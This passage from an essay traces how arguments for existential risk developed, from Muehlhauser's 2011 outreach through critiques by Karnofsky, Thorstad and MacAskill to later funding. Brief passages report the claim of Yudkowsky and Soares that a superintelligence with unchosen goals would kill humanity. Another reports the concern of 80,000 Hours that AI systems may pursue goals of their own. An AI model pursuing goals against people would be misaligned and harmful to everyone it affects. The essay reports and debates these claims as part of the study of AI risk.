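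In July 2012 Muehlhauser reviewed each goal in the strategic plan and judged that the institute had met all five of its goals for LessWrong, including recruiting supporters and publishing "lots of top-level posts". He did not say how many supporters those posts had brought in. He cited his two single-page websites as examples of new introductory material. The institute had produced no explanatory videos and few articles for other sites, because he thought they would achieve too little for their cost.

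The best evidence about what outreach raised is Muehlhauser's estimate, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the money from the institute's summer 2011 fundraiser. He had not expected the story to have so much impact. No comparable estimate exists for "Existential Risk".

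Meanwhile, supporters were growing impatient for research. One commenter on the announcement of Muehlhauser's appointment observed that Yudkowsky's years of blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Carl Shulman, who worked there, replied that more and more talented mathematicians and programmers were showing interest, but that the institute had no core research team for them to join. In his July 2012 review, Muehlhauser called the donors' impatience understandable and said he had been "fighting for" a move from movement-building to research since he became director, about a week before he published "Existential Risk".

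The institute handed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In February 2013, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced the institute's new name and a website that featured research most prominently. One donor had warned against contrasting outreach and research too sharply, since publishing a good list of unsolved problems would itself attract researchers.

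### The argument with Holden Karnofsky

Muehlhauser was still debating the basic idea of existential risk in January 2014, when he, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky discussed whether it deserves a category of its own (*conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014). Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, preferred to think about global catastrophic risks.

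Karnofsky drew a graph of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He assumed for the sake of argument that the future could be enormously valuable, but he thought that reaching it depended on continuing this rise, and that nobody fully understood why it had started. Any unprecedented disaster might end the rise permanently, even one that left most people alive. He also thought that for dangers such as engineered diseases and climate change, extinction made up a small share of the possible catastrophes, and that nobody could measure that share well enough to base a separate category on it.

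Yudkowsky agreed that climate change had a small slice but disagreed about how important that was. He argued that an event with a 90% chance of destroying the value of the whole future is ninety times as bad as an event with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone knew the percentages.

Muehlhauser applied the distinction to GiveWell's work, telling Karnofsky that its early investigations covered catastrophes that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies. He thought people could learn enough about a list of dangers to decide which deserved more attention, and Karnofsky called this their main disagreement. Karnofsky believed that predictions about the distant future had a bad record, while people who simply did good things had a very good one.

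Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "existential risk". Yudkowsky pointed out that Bostrom's definition already includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Karnofsky replied that people don't commonly use the term that way. Muehlhauser's post supports Karnofsky's point, since it uses the term only for extinction.

They also disagreed about economic growth. Karnofsky thought that a richer, more peaceful world would handle strange emergencies better, and that growth had made organisations like MIRI possible. Muehlhauser agreed that wealth generally helps, but feared that it would speed up AI more than AI safety. He argued that many teams can work on building AI at once, whereas much of the safety research has to be done in sequence. He also thought destruction was becoming easier than protection, because a nuclear bomb or a synthetic virus is easier to build than a defence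 against it. Karnofsky answered that if more people work on protection than on harm, faster progress leaves less time for the dangerous few to succeed by luck.

Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk mattered most, although the paper doesn't address whether other people are already working on the problem. Muehlhauser largely agreed with his critic on this point. He said that neglect was a major part of his own reason for working on existential risk, and that even a philosophy paper could include a few lines on such questions. His 2011 post does better than Bostrom's paper here, because it includes Tallinn's advice to look for underappreciated concerns.

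Karnofsky's objection is strongest for dangers like climate change, where the main fear is a catastrophe that most people would survive. It is weaker for AI if, as the 2008 Oxford survey suggested, a very large AI disaster would probably leave no survivors. But Karnofsky thought advanced AI was "overwhelmingly likely" to turn out well. When Yudkowsky asked whether they disagreed only because they pictured AI differently, Karnofsky said it was possible. He still thought existential risks received far too little funding, and expected that he would probably do something about them.

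## How later introductions make the case, 2013 to 2026

Less than four weeks after publishing "Existential Risk", Muehlhauser pointed LessWrong readers to a fuller treatment. In *Bostrom, “Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity”* (2011), a link post dated 11 December on the mirror site GreaterWrong, he called a draft of Bostrom's paper an "excellent, highly compressed summary". Bostrom published the finished paper as *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

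Three later introductions extend the argument. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Qureshi wrote the most recent, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

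| | What the risk is | Leading dangers | Probability | Moral ground | Request to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2011 | Human extinction | Nuclear war, with AI in a list | None | The long future | None |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI | 10–20% this century | Number of future lives | Give it priority in altruism |
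| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | AI, then engineered pandemics | 1 in 6 over a century | Past, present and future people | Support policy and research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | AI | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Survival of people now alive | Press for a worldwide ban |
| Qureshi, 2026 | Extinction, or equally severe and permanent disempowerment | AI | Other people's estimates | Scale, urgency and neglect | Consider a career in the field |

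### AI moves to the front

Bostrom's 2013 definition is close to the one he gave in 2002, but he replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four plainer classes. The first is human extinction. The second is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, when its productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible. In a "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them. Bostrom complained that most discussion had covered only extinction.

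Yudkowsky and Soares return to focusing only on extinction. They avoid Muehlhauser's trouble with nuclear war because they expect superintelligence to leave no survivors. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody can tell from these numbers which goals emerge or choose the goals precisely. In their view, a machine far smarter than people, with goals even somewhat different from ours, would have uses for the matter and energy we live on and no reason to spare us.

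Muehlhauser's post lacked this explanation. Qureshi instead explains the danger in terms of work. If AI can replace human workers, including AI researchers, each generation of systems may help build the next one faster. Some researchers think a century of progress could happen in a decade.

80,000 Hours expects several dangers to follow from such a rush. AI systems might pursue goals of their own, small groups might use them to seize power, and bioweapons might become easier to make. People might also have to share the world with digital beings whose welfare matters, and all of this could lead to war. This version depends less on a single chain of reasoning than Yudkowsky and Soares's does, but it is less clear about how people would die.

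The subject became respectable between Ord's book and these two. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours cites the statement to show that serious people are worried, but it also names prominent doubters, such as Yann LeCun, who has called fears of extinction "preposterous".

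### Probabilities that readers can dispute

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. He admitted that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment, but argued that ignorance is no reason for comfort. A scientific analysis might put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. But if one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening when the analysis is mistaken, the real risk is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

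Ord estimated the existential risk from each danger over the next hundred years. He put AI that doesn't share human values at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, which takes up much of Muehlhauser's post. One reason he gives for the low nuclear estimate is that there is no known scientific path from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

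Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found even that range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and couldn't tell whether the AI figure covered cases such as a tyrant using an obedient AI. One commenter thought the "factor of 3" just reflected rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about 3.2.

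Four years later, Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), declined to give new numbers but said which way the risks had moved. Climate risk was down, partly because people had reduced the danger by putting the world on course for lower emissions than the worst scenarios assumed. Scientists had also learned that the danger was smaller than feared. They now thought a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5–4°C of warming, a narrower range than the earlier 1.5–4.5°C.

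Nuclear risk was up after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ord saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. Several teams had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. By July 2026, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result Ord found impressive.

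Yudkowsky and Soares reject percentages of this kind. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, describes a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that a reckless government might take that gamble, but think the evidence points to "global suicide" instead. In *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic LessWrong reviewer accepted the conclusion only after adding the word "probably". That seems right, because an argument with several uncertain steps can justify great alarm without making the outcome certain.

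Qureshi's introduction shows how far experts disagree and gives no estimate of its own. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI at 5% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave it 0.38%. 80,000 Hours expects that both groups would now give higher figures, because AI has advanced quickly since.

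### From a moral imperative to a draft treaty

Unlike Muehlhauser, Bostrom offered altruists a guide, his Maxipok rule of maximising the chance of an okay outcome. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a website that accompanied his paper, suggested donating, funding research and spreading the main ideas. It also argued against stopping technological progress to avoid existential risk, because a general halt would probably fail and the resulting conflict might make matters worse. However, it argued that delaying particular technologies, such as biological weapons, made sense.

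The Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential risk* page lists a dozen of Ord's recommendations, which were aimed at governments. For example, he recommended that each major power appoint a senior official to watch for existential risks, and that countries explore making it an international crime to recklessly impose a risk of extinction. By 2026 Ord was more drastic about AI. He told Wiblin that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause. Development would resume by default after a pause, whereas society would have to decide to lift a moratorium. His median date for AI that could transform the world was 2038, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

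Yudkowsky and Soares have even drafted a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require advance notice of runs above 10²². Countries would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites open to international inspectors. If a country refused to stop, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force as a last resort. MIRI now asks its supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

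*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, but there is little sign that governments will adopt its remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a longer proposal along the same lines, concedes that the political will does not exist yet. Ord is more hopeful about verification, and often points out that the Cold War powers sawed bombers in half on runways so that the other side could see this from its spy planes.

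Later introductions still give much the same advice as Tallinn, to look for neglected problems. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work mainly on the most important risks from AI, while a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. The moral argument has changed more. Ord appeals to the future, but also to the people a catastrophe would kill and to what we owe past generations for the work they handed on. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to appeal to future generations, because readers who expect to die already have enough reason to object.

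### Do people agree with Parfit?

The appeal to the long future depends on Parfit's judgment that the step from near-extinction to extinction is far worse than the step from peace to near-extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people share this judgment, surveying about 2,500 members of the British and American public and British students.

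In the main British experiment, which had about 1,250 participants, the researchers described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction worst. The researchers then asked which step was greater, the one from no catastrophe to 80% or the one from 80% to everyone. Only 23% chose the second, so most people disagreed with Parfit, as he had guessed they would.

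But the answer changed a great deal with the wording, which the researchers varied between groups:

- When the victims were zebras, 44% found extinction uniquely bad.
- When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, 47% did.
- When the question reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, about half did.
- When it also said that survivors would go on to a future better than today's in every way, about 77% did.

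The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths. Zebra deaths and infertility are less upsetting, so people more easily notice the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

These results suggest that Muehlhauser gave up a lot by leaving out Parfit's comparison, since most readers don't make it unprompted. They also lend some support to Anissimov's defence of the space painting, since describing a good future persuaded participants most, though the experiment described it in words. But changing people's answers does not show that Parfit was right. Someone who cares mainly about actual victims could say that the longer descriptions distracted participants from those victims.

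### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

Bostrom's paper gives numbers where Parfit was vague. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and a life lasts a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as a million lives. (The Future of Humanity Institute page gives a result a hundred times larger, apparently by mistake.) Bostrom's estimates for space settlement and simulated minds are vastly higher.

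The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) without disputing that future lives matter. Let *r* be the chance of an existential catastrophe in each century and *v* the value of each century that humanity survives. If the risk never changes, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At Ord's 1 in 6, that comes to only five centuries. If this century's risk is reduced by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century.

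The result is surprising because people who warn of high risk usually think it makes prevention more valuable. But in this model, high risk also means that whoever survives this century will probably not last long afterwards.

Ord's view of the future avoids this problem. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could reach "existential security", in which risk is low and stays low. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and one in a million in every later one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then adds nearly 17,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 1 in 6. The size of the benefit depends on how far and how soon the risk falls.

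Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Settling other planets might protect humanity from an asteroid, for example, but would not obviously help against a hostile AI. In *agb's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, agb asked for the best evidence that extinction risk will eventually become extremely low, after often seeing people argue only that nobody can be sure it won't.

But in the example above, even a 1% chance of the safe future makes the same reduction worth over 160 centuries. A society that had learned to control engineered diseases and AI might well face few new dangers that were equally hard to control. It is hard to say whether 1% is a reasonable figure or just a way of rescuing the conclusion, and the astronomical argument depends on the answer.

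In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad raises a second problem, which applies directly to Bostrom's tiny reduction. For humanity to have even a 1 in 10⁸ chance of surviving the full billion years, the risk in each of those ten million centuries can be no more than about two in a million. The reduction looks trivial only if surviving the present danger also ensures survival through all the later centuries.

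### Arguments that need no astronomical stakes

Carl Shulman, who supplied survey figures in the comments on Muehlhauser's post, thinks governments should do much more whether or not they accept such arithmetic. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), he and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for safety rules. They suggest spending less than $400 billion could lower the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

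For a population of 330 million, that would save 330,000 American lives on average. Agencies value each life saved at roughly $10 million, so the benefit would be around $3.3 trillion before discounting. The spending would pay for itself even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.012 percentage points. This argument doesn't require caring about people a million years from now, or even about people in other countries.

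The argument's weak point is the size of the risk reduction it assumes. The successful forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is about 0.05 percentage points a decade if the risk is spread evenly, less than the assumed reduction. But removing only part of that risk could still bring enough benefit to cover the cost, and governments could also reduce other risks, including catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Shulman and Thornley accept that this approach would not pay for everything that people concerned with the far future might want. They think such people should mostly argue for it anyway in politics, because voters have not agreed to make large sacrifices for distant generations.

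William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has a different complaint. He cares about the far future but doubts that survival should dominate the effort to improve it. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with colleagues, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation will achieve only 10% of the value it could. The expected loss from failing to survive is then 2% of the value of the best possible future (20% of 10%). The expected loss from surviving but falling short is 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much.

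In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi turn this into an argument against Maxipok. They argue that many futures lie between very good and nearly worthless. Maxipok would make sense if almost none did, because then only the chance of getting a very good future instead of a nearly worthless one would matter. They also argue that choices that don't lead to catastrophe can have lasting effects. For example, the first rules for governing advanced AI or dividing up resources in space might shape everything that follows.

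Bostrom could answer that a future with only a tenth of its possible value is already an existential catastrophe, of the kind he calls a flawed realisation. That would save the rule, but the rule would then cover most of what MacAskill wants and would no longer put extinction first. A better reply is that the size of a problem doesn't show how much anyone can do about it. Extinction is certainly permanent, whereas later generations may be able to correct bad laws and bad values. MacAskill's figures are also only illustrative.

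### Muehlhauser as a grantmaker

In 2015 Muehlhauser left MIRI for the funder that became Open Philanthropy and later Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Karnofsky had argued with him the year before about whether existential risk deserved its own category. Muehlhauser started there as a research analyst and is now listed on its staff page as managing director of AI governance and international policy.

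Muehlhauser's team directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. That is about 1,400 times Tallinn's gift of about $100,000 to the Singularity Institute in 2011. The team supports research, advocacy and technical work, such as ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement about AI. Until recently, Muehlhauser's portfolio also included American AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he helped recruit Watney to take that over, though Muehlhauser's team may still make some American grants for a while.

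In 2011 Muehlhauser described discussion of existential risk as largely confined to academia and a few government agencies. The funder Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026 towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and says its biggest constraint is a shortage of people to give the money away.
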